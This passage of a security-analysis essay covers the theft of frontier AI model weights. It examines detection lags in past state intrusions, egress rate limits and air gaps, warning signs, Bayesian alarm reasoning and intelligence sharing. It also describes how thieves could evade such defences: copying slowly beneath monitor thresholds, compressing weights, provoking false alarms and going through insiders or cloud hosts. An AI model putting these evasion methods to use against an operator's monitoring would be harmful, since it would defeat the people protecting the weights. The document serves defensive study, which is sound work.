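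Storm-0558 may have waited much longer. In 2023 it read email at 22 organisations with a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret that let it pass as a legitimate user. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, but nine months later it still didn't know how or when the group got the key. The company suspects a connection with the 2021 intrusion but gave the board no specific evidence. If the group took the key then, it waited 21 to 25 months before the first known use.

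Storm-0558's theft of a Microsoft signing key is probably the best public parallel to stolen weights, because Microsoft learned of the theft only when someone used the stolen key. But Storm-0558 had to use the key on Microsoft's servers, where a customer could see the result, while a thief doesn't have to run a stolen model on the developer's servers. A state that wants an economic advantage from the model also has more reason to hurry.

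### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Mandiant calls the number of days an intrusion goes undetected "dwell time". The median across all its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

Espionage cases stayed hidden for a median of 122 days, as did cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The IT worker figure is relevant to AI developers because these workers, like Ding, have legitimate access. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a malicious program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. A few very long cases can raise an average much more than a median, so 393 days may overstate what was typical even for those intruders.

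The figures can be applied to the invented campaign described earlier, in which the thieves needed 190 days from first access to the end of the copying. A developer that discovered them after 122 days would have 68 days' warning before the copying ended. A developer that took 393 days would discover them 203 days after it ended. Even the median is not very reassuring, because half of the espionage cases lasted at least that long.

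Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of all 2025 investigations. An outsider told them in 34 percent, and the attackers announced themselves in 14 percent.

### Seven cases with dates

The public record contains a few state intrusions with reasonably good dates, and two cases at AI companies. The last column shows the time from the earliest known start to discovery.

| Case | Earliest known start | Discovery | Who discovered it | Public disclosure | Detection lag |
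|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | November 2020 | FireEye, a security company | December 2020 | 22 months |
| Storm-0558 at Microsoft | 15 May 2023 | 15 June 2023 | US State Department, a customer | 11 July 2023 | 1 month |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | Microsoft | 19 January 2024 | About 1.5 months |
| Volt Typhoon | Early 2019 or before | By February 2024 for the oldest footholds | Reported by US agencies | May 2023, with the oldest footholds in February 2024 | At least 5 years |
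| Salt Typhoon | 2022 or 2023 | 2024 | CISA, on federal networks | September 2024 | 12 to 24 months |
| Linwei Ding at Google | About May 2022 | Probably December 2023 to March 2024 | Not public in the trial summary | March 2024 | 19 to 22 months |
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Not public | July 2024 | Under 4 months |

The median of the seven lags is about 18 months, but it could be as low as 12 or as high as 22 because two of the lags are ranges. The figure for Volt Typhoon is only a minimum, but a higher figure wouldn't change the median because that lag is already the longest.

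**SolarWinds.** SolarWinds first traced the suspicious activity to September 2019, 14 months before the campaign was discovered. In May 2021, TechTarget reported that the company had moved the date back to January 2019 and still didn't know when the intruders had first got in. The intruders removed their code in June 2020, and SolarWinds didn't notice that either. FireEye found the campaign in November 2020 because it was a victim itself, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) cites SolarWinds' estimate that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the altered software. The intruders broke into fewer than 100 of them, which may have helped them stay hidden.

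The State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion through an alert it had written itself, using a detailed activity log that it paid Microsoft extra for. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the department investigated anyway and called Microsoft the next day. Microsoft took ten more days to work out that the intruders had a signing key. If the group stole that key in 2021, the detection lag for the theft was 22 to 26 months rather than one month, which would put the median for the seven cases between 19 and 22 months.

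The dates are vaguest for two Chinese groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. US authorities first publicly described Volt Typhoon in May 2023, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese state-backed hackers have been hiding in US critical infrastructure*. Nine months later, CISA and its partners reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and probably operated for one to two years before anyone discovered it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says* (2025). CISA had first seen the group on government networks. Some of the largest telecommunications companies heard of it only from a Wall Street Journal article, according to Starks's *‘Whatever we did was not enough’*.

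**Linwei Ding** copied more than 2,000 pages from Google over about 11 months. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and a trial jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department's summary doesn't give the date Google noticed the copying. Google probably hadn't grasped its scale by December 2023, because Ding still worked there and downloaded the documents that month, less than two weeks before resigning. It must have done so by the indictment, and these two dates give the range in the table. The jury found that he acted to benefit the Chinese government, but that doesn't mean a state service planned the theft, and a trained recruit might have hidden it better.

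The intruder at OpenAI got into an internal forum where employees discussed new technology, and took details of how the company designed its systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) adds that the intruder did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its AI. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. According to Verdict, they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so the case may not belong in a sample of state campaigns. Without it, the median is 15.5 to 22 months.

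The OpenAI case is more informative about disclosure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that the company told neither the public nor the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach about 15 months after the staff meeting. Microsoft took seven days to disclose the Midnight Blizzard intrusion. A state that wants frontier models can target any of several developers, and the others get no warning until the first victim tells someone.

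In the SolarWinds, Storm-0558 and Salt Typhoon campaigns, someone other than the main victim noticed the intrusion first. Microsoft detected Midnight Blizzard itself, after one of the shortest delays in the seven cases. Seven cases are too few to show that companies that find their own intruders find them sooner. But an AI developer has reason to be uneasy about relying on outsiders, because its weights sit in its own systems and no customer checks the logs to see who has read them.

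### Why these figures mislead

The most serious problem is that analysts cannot count undiscovered campaigns. Suppose ten intrusions begin in the same month, and defenders find four after one month, three after six months and three after three years. An analyst looking one year after they began would see only seven, with a median time to discovery of one month. Once all ten have been found, the median is six months.

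Mandiant partly avoids this error because it groups cases by the year it investigated them. An intrusion that began in 2020 can therefore still appear in the figures for 2025. But an intrusion that is never discovered never appears in the figures, and even a thorough clean-up may miss some. GAO warned in 2022 that the intruders in the SolarWinds campaign might still have undiscovered access to the networks of government agencies and private companies.

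Some discovered cases are missing too, because the victims did not make them public. Insurance Journal (2025) carried a Bloomberg report of a previously undisclosed seven-month intrusion at an unnamed American telecommunications company, beginning in the summer of 2023. It's unclear whether Salt Typhoon was responsible. If the seven months ended with the intrusion's discovery, adding this case to the table would lower the median from about 18 months to about 12.

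Missing cases can distort the median in either direction. State intrusions that last for years lead to government reports or trials, but those that a company stops within a week seldom do. This probably explains much of the gap between the 18-month median for the well-known cases and Mandiant's four-month figure for espionage. Mandiant's figure is the better guide to a typical discovered intrusion, though it covers only organisations that called in Mandiant. The well-known cases are better evidence of how long a capable state can stay hidden when things go well for it.

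Even for discovered intrusions, the measured lag often underestimates how long the intruder was hidden. The start date comes from records of network activity, which many organisations keep for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that a company with such records can't see how an intruder who has been there for nearly 400 days got in. The Storm-0558 intrusion apparently began 31 days before its discovery, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have started earlier, because the usual practice was to keep logs for 30 days. The published start date of 15 May has some independent support, since the first attack server that investigators identified dates from the same day.

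The general median of 14 days has a different flaw. It includes attacks by criminals who want their victims to know about them, such as ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand money. In 44 percent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A thief of weights has no such reason to reveal itself, so a developer that used the 14-day figure to plan for state theft would be badly overconfident about how soon it would detect the intrusion.

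The mix of cases also makes the trend hard to interpret. Kutscher suggests that the general median rose from 11 to 14 days because intruders are getting better at evading defences. The full Mandiant report attributes the rise largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, which seems the safer explanation. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 percent in 2024, so the median could have risen even if spies had become no better at hiding.

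Finally, the victims in these samples differ from AI data centres, and the intruders had different goals from someone stealing weights. Spies who read email or telephone records learn more every day they stay. According to the US agencies, Volt Typhoon was holding its position so that it could disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, so it needed to stay hidden for years. Someone who wants one model's weights can leave as soon as the copy is complete. The long lags show how long a state can hide if it needs to, but a theft of weights might take far less time. A thief who leaves early also gives the developer less activity to notice, and the records may have been deleted before anyone looks.

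It is less clear whether an AI developer would notice intruders sooner than these victims did. A developer can keep the weights on relatively few machines and watch those closely, which a telephone company can't do with its customers' calls. But Mandiant found intruders who had stayed for more than a year on equipment that can't run the usual monitoring software, and large data centres contain a lot of it. The Ding case doesn't settle the question either, because although Google failed to stop an employee who was copying documents for 11 months, he took 2,000 pages of text. The weights of a frontier model are far larger, so their transfer would be much harder to miss.

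## How long does it take to copy the weights out, and can a developer make it longer?

Copying is the one stage of a theft whose minimum length the developer can partly set. A state decides for itself how long to study a company or wait inside its network, but it can't send a file out faster than the connection will carry it:

*copying time = file size ÷ outgoing rate*

A byte is eight bits, so a file of 10 terabytes (10 trillion bytes) is 80 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to send it. At 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections, the same file takes about 93 days.

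| File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 4 hours | 2 days | 19 days |
| 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 5 days | 46 days |
| 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 9 days | 93 days |

The rate in the formula is the combined rate of every connection the thief can use, from every place that holds a copy of the weights. If ten data centres each allow 10 megabits per second, the developer can't count on the theft taking 93 days.

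The file sizes are estimates, because developers rarely publish them. The 10-terabyte figure comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, which is a scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. Dean estimated the size of the largest models, using one byte per weight, as 4 terabytes at the end of 2025, 8 at the end of 2026 and 10 in April 2027.

### Limits on outgoing data

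A developer can make copying take longer by capping the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's security systems can also block unusually heavy traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems as experimental, whereas many of its other new controls followed established practice. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. The limits were presumably not that low yet. Anthropic also reported that setting them improved its ability to detect intruders, because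 it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote in a risk report that they made copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the permitted rate, so outsiders can't work out how long copying would take. Anthropic has also said that these protections aren't designed to stop state services that specifically target it, or insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. The limits may still slow such a thief.

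The strictest limit is an air gap, keeping the weights on a network with no connection to the outside. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually need one. By May 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its work, and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

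A model that serves customers has to send them answers, so some data must get out. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the plan for the prototype, which included "green lines" for limited remote connections. The data rate these lines allow would matter as much as the isolation around them.

### Why a text service can bear a low limit

A developer couldn't put its whole business behind a connection of 10 megabits per second. At about four bytes per token, that connection can carry roughly 300,000 tokens of text per second, enough for about 6,000 customers at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. A popular service has many more customers than that, and one that generates video needs far more capacity for each customer.

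*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers capping the total data sent out as well as the rate. If all the answers a model gives over its lifetime take up less space than its weights, the developer can let every answer through and still make a full copy impossible by that route.

Whether the model's answers take up less space than its weights depends on how many tokens it generates. The author started from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, under which a developer gets the most from its training budget by using about 20 tokens of training text for each weight. A 10-terabyte model with one byte per weight has 10 trillion weights, so it would train on 200 trillion tokens. Suppose it then generates the same number of tokens for customers. At 10 bits per token, the answers would come to 250 terabytes,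 or 25 times the size of the weights.

The developer could reduce the amount of data leaving the protected area by placing a weaker model, one it wouldn't mind losing, outside it. The weaker model would predict most of each answer, and the protected area would send only what is needed to correct its predictions. Redwood's author thought this might, optimistically, reduce each token to 0.1 bits. The answers would then total 2.5 terabytes, a quarter the size of the weights.

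But the number of tokens is a guess. The author thought a developer's best model might process 10 or even 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and called this the main uncertainty. If the model generated 100 times as many, even the compressed answers would be 25 times the size of the weights. The calculation also works less well for cheaper models, which developers often make small and use heavily.

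Some of those tokens never have to leave the protected area. Customers' questions are inbound, and the developer can keep the model's hidden reasoning and discarded drafts inside. Company researchers who use the model heavily could also work on machines inside the area.

Even if the permitted traffic is larger than the weights, a thief can't easily use all of it. Most of it is answers to customers, who may complain if something is wrong with what they receive. The thief would have to interfere with a large share of the traffic for a long time, which is hard to hide.

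Redwood's author estimated about a 25 percent chance that the proposed limits would cheaply ensure that nobody could take the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. The author acknowledged not being a security expert, and the main uncertainty depends on figures that only the developers have.

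### AI 2027's two months

Dean includes copying time in his definition of security. In his version of RAND's scale, a company reaches a given level if it has a 95 percent chance of preventing the attacker with the same number from stealing its weights in under two months, so a theft that takes ten weeks wouldn't count against the company.

The deadline makes more sense for a thief who wants to catch up economically than for the kind of thief Nevo worried about most, who may not mind getting the model a month later.

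For a 10-terabyte model in April 2027, Dean calculated that a thief would have to copy 5 terabytes a month, or about 15 megabits per second, to finish in time. His figures for earlier dates don't all fit the definition. For December 2026, he gave a size of 8 terabytes and a required rate of 2.5 terabytes a month, at which copying would take more than three months.

Dean thought the main challenge in reaching level 3 was restricting fast connections out of data centres. That level is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. In the scenario, the leading American company has reached level 3 by early 2027, but China still steals its best model. The company later closes many of its fast connections, with little harm to its research, so that another theft like the first would take more than three months. For a 10-terabyte model, that means a total transfer rate of no more than about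 10 megabits per second.

The three months come from a fictional story, and nobody has measured such a minimum at a real company. Even in the story, the limit alone can't guarantee safety against a top-priority state operation. The fictional company also has its data centres inspected, and the story's American intelligence agencies are confident they would learn in advance if China were preparing such an operation. That confidence seems optimistic, because a hacking service has to mobilise very little for a theft.

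### What can shorten or bypass the copying stage

A thief may be able to compress the weights before sending them. Brown and Mazeika estimated in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that this could cut the copying time from months to days. Developers may also build smaller models. Dean expected more efficient algorithms to shrink the best models from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 by December. A developer that halves the size of its model has to halve the permitted transfer rate to keep the same copying time.

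Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since a few small storage drives can hold 10 terabytes. Redwood's author proposed data centres with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups and watch each other. Anthropic's work on isolated environments did not focus on physical security, but in October 2026 the company added a goal for the physical security of its data centres as it began building more of its own.

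Insiders are a problem for a similar reason. A developer has to move its weights between machines and sites, so some employees must be able to open a fast route for the weights, and one of those employees could misuse it. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, which helps unless both employees are working for the thief or the second approves requests without much thought. Dean assumed that, at the end of 2024, about 1,000 employees of a leading American AI company worked with model weights in their daily research.

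A developer may not control the data center that holds its weights. Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (the RSP is Anthropic's safety policy) argues that an AI company can protect its weights no better than the companies that supply its computers can. If a host's employee can reach the weights by a route that the developer doesn't monitor, the developer's limit on copying speed won't slow them down.

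Intruders may not need to copy the weights. Redwood's author pointed out that they could secretly run the model on the developer's own machines and take only its answers, which are small enough to pass through almost any limit on outgoing data. This is less harmful than theft because the developer can still shut the intruders out.

### Slower copying may be quieter

Anthropic wants its limits to slow a thief down and make the theft easier to detect. These aims can conflict, because a thief who copies slowly enough produces no unusual surge in traffic.

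Suppose that without a limit a thief copies 10 terabytes in 22 hours, and the developer has a 50 percent chance of noticing the surge in time. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the copying takes 93 days. If the developer has a chance *p* of noticing it on any one day, the chance of noticing before the end is

*1 − (1 − p)⁹³*

With a daily chance of 1 percent, the total chance of detection is 61 percent, so the limit has helped. With a daily chance of 0.1 percent, the total is 9 percent, so the limit has made the theft much harder to detect. At about 0.74 percent a day, the limit makes no difference. All these chances are invented, but a developer could estimate its own by having a test team copy harmless files out at different speeds.

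The formula probably overstates the chance of detecting slow copying, because it treats each day as an independent chance to catch it. If a monitoring system can't tell the copying from ordinary traffic on the first day, it may still be unable to on the ninetieth. The extra days help most if something changes during them, such as another victim sending a warning or the security team starting a new search.

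The developer can also keep a running total of the traffic sent to each destination over several months. A transfer of 10 megabits per second may look normal on any given day, but it adds up to 10 terabytes after 93 days, and a running total is more likely to reveal it. Redwood's author suggested putting several independent counters on the outgoing cables, so that an intruder who tampered with one would still have to defeat the others.

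In the invented campaign, the thieves began copying on day 300, finished on day 310 and went unnoticed until day 340. If a limit had stretched the copying to 93 days, the developer would have caught them with 53 days of copying left. But the limit would not have helped the developer detect the theft, and if the developer had noticed nothing until day 400, the thieves would have had the whole file for a week.

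## Which signs could reveal a campaign before the weights are gone?

Slower copying helps only if the developer notices the theft in time, which is more likely if it has decided beforehand what to look for. The developer can use Grabo's method of listing the steps an enemy has to take, though the steps will be different here. The list below groups signs by how long before the end of the copying they might appear.

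| Range | Sign | Who is best placed to see it | Possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | A government makes frontier AI a national priority | Anyone who reads its published plans | Years, with no date attached |
| Long | Its companies run short of the chips they need to train their own models | Trade officials and market analysts | Months to years |
| Long | It orders a spy service to get a particular model | A foreign intelligence service | Weeks to a year or more |
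| Medium | Strangers approach employees for information | The employees | Weeks to months |
| Medium | An employee looks for information the job doesn't require | The developer's security team | Days to months |
| Medium | Intruders break into a supplier | The supplier, or a government cyber agency | Days to more than a year |
| Medium | Intruders break into a similar company | That company | Days to months |
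| Short | Someone opens the weight storage without a normal reason | The developer, or the company that hosts its servers | Hours to weeks |
| Short | Unusual amounts of data leave the network | The developer or its host | Hours to about three months, depending on the limits on outgoing data |

The lead times are rough inferences from past intrusions, RAND's attacker grades and the copying times in the previous section. Nobody has measured them for a theft of weights. A real campaign may show the signs in a different order or not at all.

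### How much should one sign change an estimate?

A sign's diagnostic value is how much more likely the sign is during a campaign than when there is none. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a state is trying to steal a company's weights. They then see a sign that would appear in 40 percent of campaigns, but also 10 percent of the time when there is no campaign. The sign is four times as likely during a campaign, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

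If 2,000 companies were in the same position, each with a 5 percent chance of being a target, we would expect 100 to be targets and 1,900 not to be. The sign would appear at 40 of the targets and 190 of the others, so about 17 percent of the 230 companies that see it would be targets.

Suppose the analysts see a second, independent sign that is just as informative. It appears at 16 of those 40 targets and 19 of the other 190 companies. Of the 35 companies with both signs, 16 are targets, or about 46 percent.

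Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers more quickly if the chances are written as odds:

*odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio*

A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. One sign makes them 4 to 19, and two make them 16 to 19.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate:

| Chance before any sign | After one sign | After two independent signs |
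|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4 percent | 14 percent |
| 5 percent | 17 percent | 46 percent |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |

Analysts have no confirmed thefts from which to estimate a base rate, so two of them can agree about every sign and still disagree about whether to raise the alarm.

The second sign also has to be independent of the first. A newspaper story about spies might lead employees to report more strangers and the security team to search more logs in the same week. If the story prompted both signs, the second leaves the chance at 17 percent.

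Not seeing a sign is also evidence, though usually weaker. In the example, 60 of the 100 targets and 1,710 of the other 1,900 companies don't see the first sign, so its absence lowers the chance that a company is a target only from 5 to about 3.4 percent.

### Why constant signs carry little information

Large companies constantly receive phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords. If a developer is certain to receive them whether or not a state is after its weights, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5 percent. Rivalry between the United States and China is a good reason to start from a higher estimate, but it also existed last month, so it can't show that anything has changed.

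In the 2025 fiscal year, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances. The figure comes from a New York Times investigation summarised in Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*. The total was about 7 percent higher than the year before, but that increase would do little to help an analyst decide whether a particular company is a target this month.

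Signs that are always present, such as phishing aimed at everyone in a company, are weak evidence of a campaign. They become more useful when they change in a way that a campaign would explain, for example, when the phishing suddenly concentrates on the few people who can approve access to the weights.

A state whose companies lack the chips to train a leading model has more reason to steal one, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. But US export controls have restricted China's supply of advanced chips since 2022, so the shortage itself gives little new warning. A sudden loss of supply, or the failure of a national company's big training run, would be more informative.

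Of the long-range signs, an order to steal a particular model would be the strongest evidence of a campaign, because it has hardly any innocent explanation, but it is also the hardest to see. In the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. This should help the agencies learn which states are falling behind, but the memorandum doesn't specifically mention plans to steal American models. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

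### Approaches to employees

Employees are often the first to notice a spy. Early in 2026, a woman approached a Google AI engineer at a gym in New York and said that she came from a town near his and shared his interest in climbing. He declined her invitation to dinner and met her again the next day near his hotel. He reported this to Google's security team, who later told him that she was very probably a spy. According to Key4biz, a member of that team told the New York Times that such suspected cases had nearly doubled in a year.

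The increase may reflect more spies, or employees reporting more of what they see. AI companies now train their staff to be suspicious. OpenAI has described to its employees a spy who brings a child to a playground and chats with a colleague there about work, and people at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings (Wall Street Journal account in Mint, *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*). This training should lead to more reports of both real spies and harmless strangers, so a company can't compare this year's count with last year's without accounting for the training.

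An approach to an employee also doesn't show whether the spy wants the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identified 44 ways to steal the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, and noted that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of this knowledge away. Nobody can pass on terabytes of weights that way. Someone who befriends a researcher may therefore be after ideas, while someone who approaches the people who run the storage systems is more likely to be after the weights.

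Foreign contacts are weak evidence on their own. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, so many innocent employees talk regularly to people in their home countries. Suppose 2,000 employees of a company have such contacts and two of them are spying. A security team that investigated all 2,000 would investigate 999 innocent people for every spy. It would probably also discourage employees from reporting suspicious approaches by strangers.

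Even contact with a suspected spy may be weak evidence of theft. In late 2026 Nvidia's chief executive stepped down after reports of his relationship with a customer whom US authorities suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later and cited high-level government guidance that his return posed no risk to national security, according to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, which draws on Financial Times reporting.

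### The recorder at OpenAI

A court case from October 2026 gives an example of a possible sign. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September. The company determined that someone had installed it on about 28 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested one of OpenAI's engineers on 9 October.

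The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have charged him under a law against secret recording and say they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) that it has found no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The case is therefore evidence about insiders in general and may have nothing to do with a state or with weights.

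If the allegations are true, several signs came before the listening device was found. Security cameras recorded the engineer near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. He had also inquired about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). According to a prosecution filing reported in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he exchanged messages through 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia.

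None of these signs would have stood out much at the time, because people walk past conference rooms, look up calendars and hear from possible employers at home. The footage became useful once OpenAI found the recorder and had a reason to check who had been near the room. The company could have seen the footage and perhaps the inquiries, but not the private messages, so it never had all the evidence.

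Detection may also have been slower than the two days between installation and discovery suggest. Investigators reportedly found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings. If so, the recording probably began well before 28 September.

Companies can reduce this problem by checking what employees do after they join. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells tools for detecting insider threats, told the Wall Street Journal that companies have traditionally verified someone's identity and then trusted what they do. That approach can miss an employee who passes every check when hired and starts stealing a year later.

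### Break-ins at suppliers and similar companies

Intruders can reach a developer through a supplier, even if the developer guards its own network well. In October 2026 the newsletter thezvi reported that security testers on the defenders' side had exploited flaws in third-party software to get into the Slack system that Anthropic's staff use for internal messages. Slack messages aren't weights, but a thief could learn from them where the weights are and who can reach them.

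Most break-ins at suppliers have nothing to do with AI weights, because suppliers have many customers and criminals have many reasons to attack them. A break-in is a stronger sign of a campaign to steal weights if the intruders ignored everything else and looked for one developer's credentials. The supplier can see this in its records, but the developer will know only if the supplier reports it.

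The same is true of a break-in at another AI company. If a state tries to steal a frontier model from one developer and fails, the next developer has good reason to raise its estimate of its own risk. The warning time depends largely on how soon the first victim discloses the break-in, and OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in quiet for more than a year.

### Why good alarms still produce mostly false ones

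Signs from activity involving the weights are more specific, but a busy developer's systems open and move the weights constantly. Suppose they do this 10,000 times a day and a monitor wrongly flags one legitimate action in 1,000. That produces 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. Suppose also that one real theft occurs that year and the monitor has a 90 percent chance of flagging it.

The alarm is 900 times more likely to go off for a theft than for a legitimate action. Yet only about one alarm in 4,000 would signal a real theft, because thefts are so much rarer than legitimate actions.

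The developer can add a second check, such as whether an approved job explains the transfer. If 1 percent of false alarms and 80 percent of thefts lack an approved job, about 37 false alarms a year remain, and about one in 50 of the remaining alarms is real. But the two checks together catch 72 percent of thefts instead of 90, so the developer might still want someone to look briefly at the alarms that an approved job seems to explain. These numbers are invented, but a developer can measure the false alarm rate from its own records and estimate how often the checks would catch a theft by having a test team imitate one.

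Alarm fatigue further reduces the chance of catching a campaign. An analyst who has dismissed 3,000 alarms may dismiss the next one without looking, and then the monitor's 90 percent detection rate matters little. Unannounced tests also help with this, because they measure whether analysts still investigate alarms as well as whether the software raises them. If analysts start missing the tests, the company has too many alarms or too few analysts.

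A company can also make false alarms less disruptive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is milder for a developer deciding whether to allow one transfer, because it can pause the transfer for an hour, call the employee who started it and let it continue if there is a good explanation.

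### Deliberate deception

The calculations so far assume that the thieves don't try to change the signs. If they learn which sign a developer watches for, they can avoid producing it. Suppose this cuts the chance that the sign appears during a campaign from 40 to 10 percent, the same as when there is no campaign. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the developer can't infer anything about a campaign from whether the sign appears. A developer that has noticed nothing might wrongly feel reassured.

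AI may make it easier for attackers to hide. Google reported in September 2026 that Chinese hackers were putting AI on networks they had breached and that this helped them stay hidden, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). Some attackers were building systems that could carry out large parts of an intrusion with less human involvement.

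The best signs to watch for are steps that thieves can't easily avoid. Thieves can choose which employee to deceive, but to copy the weights over the network they have to send out terabytes of data. A running total of outgoing traffic will therefore catch some thieves who have avoided every earlier sign. The developer should keep the exact alert thresholds secret, which makes it harder to share the list of indicators with other companies, since each additional reader could leak it.

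Thieves can also cause false alarms on purpose, for example by setting off a monitor every week until the security team ignores it or raises its threshold. Egypt's yearly exercises dulled Israeli suspicions in a similar way before the 1973 war. A developer should therefore treat an unexplained rise in false alarms as a warning sign. Thieves could also launch a noisy attack on one office to draw the security team away from the weights. The simplest defence against this is to assign some people to watch the weights whatever else is happening.

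False evidence could also point to the wrong state or an innocent employee. A developer can usually block the intruders' route before it knows who they are, so it can assign blame later. This delay is harder for governments, because they need to identify the responsible state before punishing it.

A developer might use deception too, by storing a fake set of weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. An attempt to copy it would be very strong evidence of attempted theft, provided that backup software and other automated tools don't access it and few employees know it is fake.

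### What developers and governments can each see

Developers have records of who opened the weights and how much data left the network. They generally don't have classified intelligence about what foreign spy services have been told to steal. Governments may have that intelligence, but they don't normally see a private company's internal records. A supplier or another victim may hold other evidence.

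Suppose an intelligence agency has one sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 and the company has a different sign with the same ratio. If both start from a 5 percent chance of a campaign, each would raise its estimate to 17 percent on its own and might decide to wait. If they shared what they knew, both would raise it to 46 percent.

Sharing can make the second sign less informative, though, because a company warned by the agency will search its records harder and find more odd but harmless events. For example, the harder search might raise the chance of finding something odd from 40 to 60 percent when there is a campaign, and from 10 to 20 percent when there is none. The company's likelihood ratio would then fall from 4 to 3, and the combined estimate from 46 to about 39 percent. That is still well above 17 percent, and the harder search is more likely to find a real intruder. But analysts shouldn't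 treat the company's findings as if it had made them without the warning.

Intelligence agencies and AI companies both have reasons not to share everything they know. A detailed warning from an agency can reveal to the foreign intelligence service how the agency learned of its plan. A company's records may contain customers' data and trade secrets, and news of a break-in can damage its business. An agency can sometimes protect its source by telling the company which systems to check without explaining why, but then the company can't judge how strong the evidence is.

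### Which sharing channels exist, and how fast are they?

The main new American channel for sharing warnings in 2026 comes from the June memorandum. In it, Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until about 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, and running joint exercises in which friendly teams attack a company's systems. The text sets a deadline for creating the partnerships but none for passing on a warning. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can decline.

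An executive order three days earlier asked companies to let the government test advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. DeCesare (2026), in *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*, describes the order as a call for closer collaboration between government and AI developers. The agencies could learn from the tests when a model worth stealing is about to appear, but they couldn't use the tests to see into the developer's network, and the weights may have been at risk for months by then.

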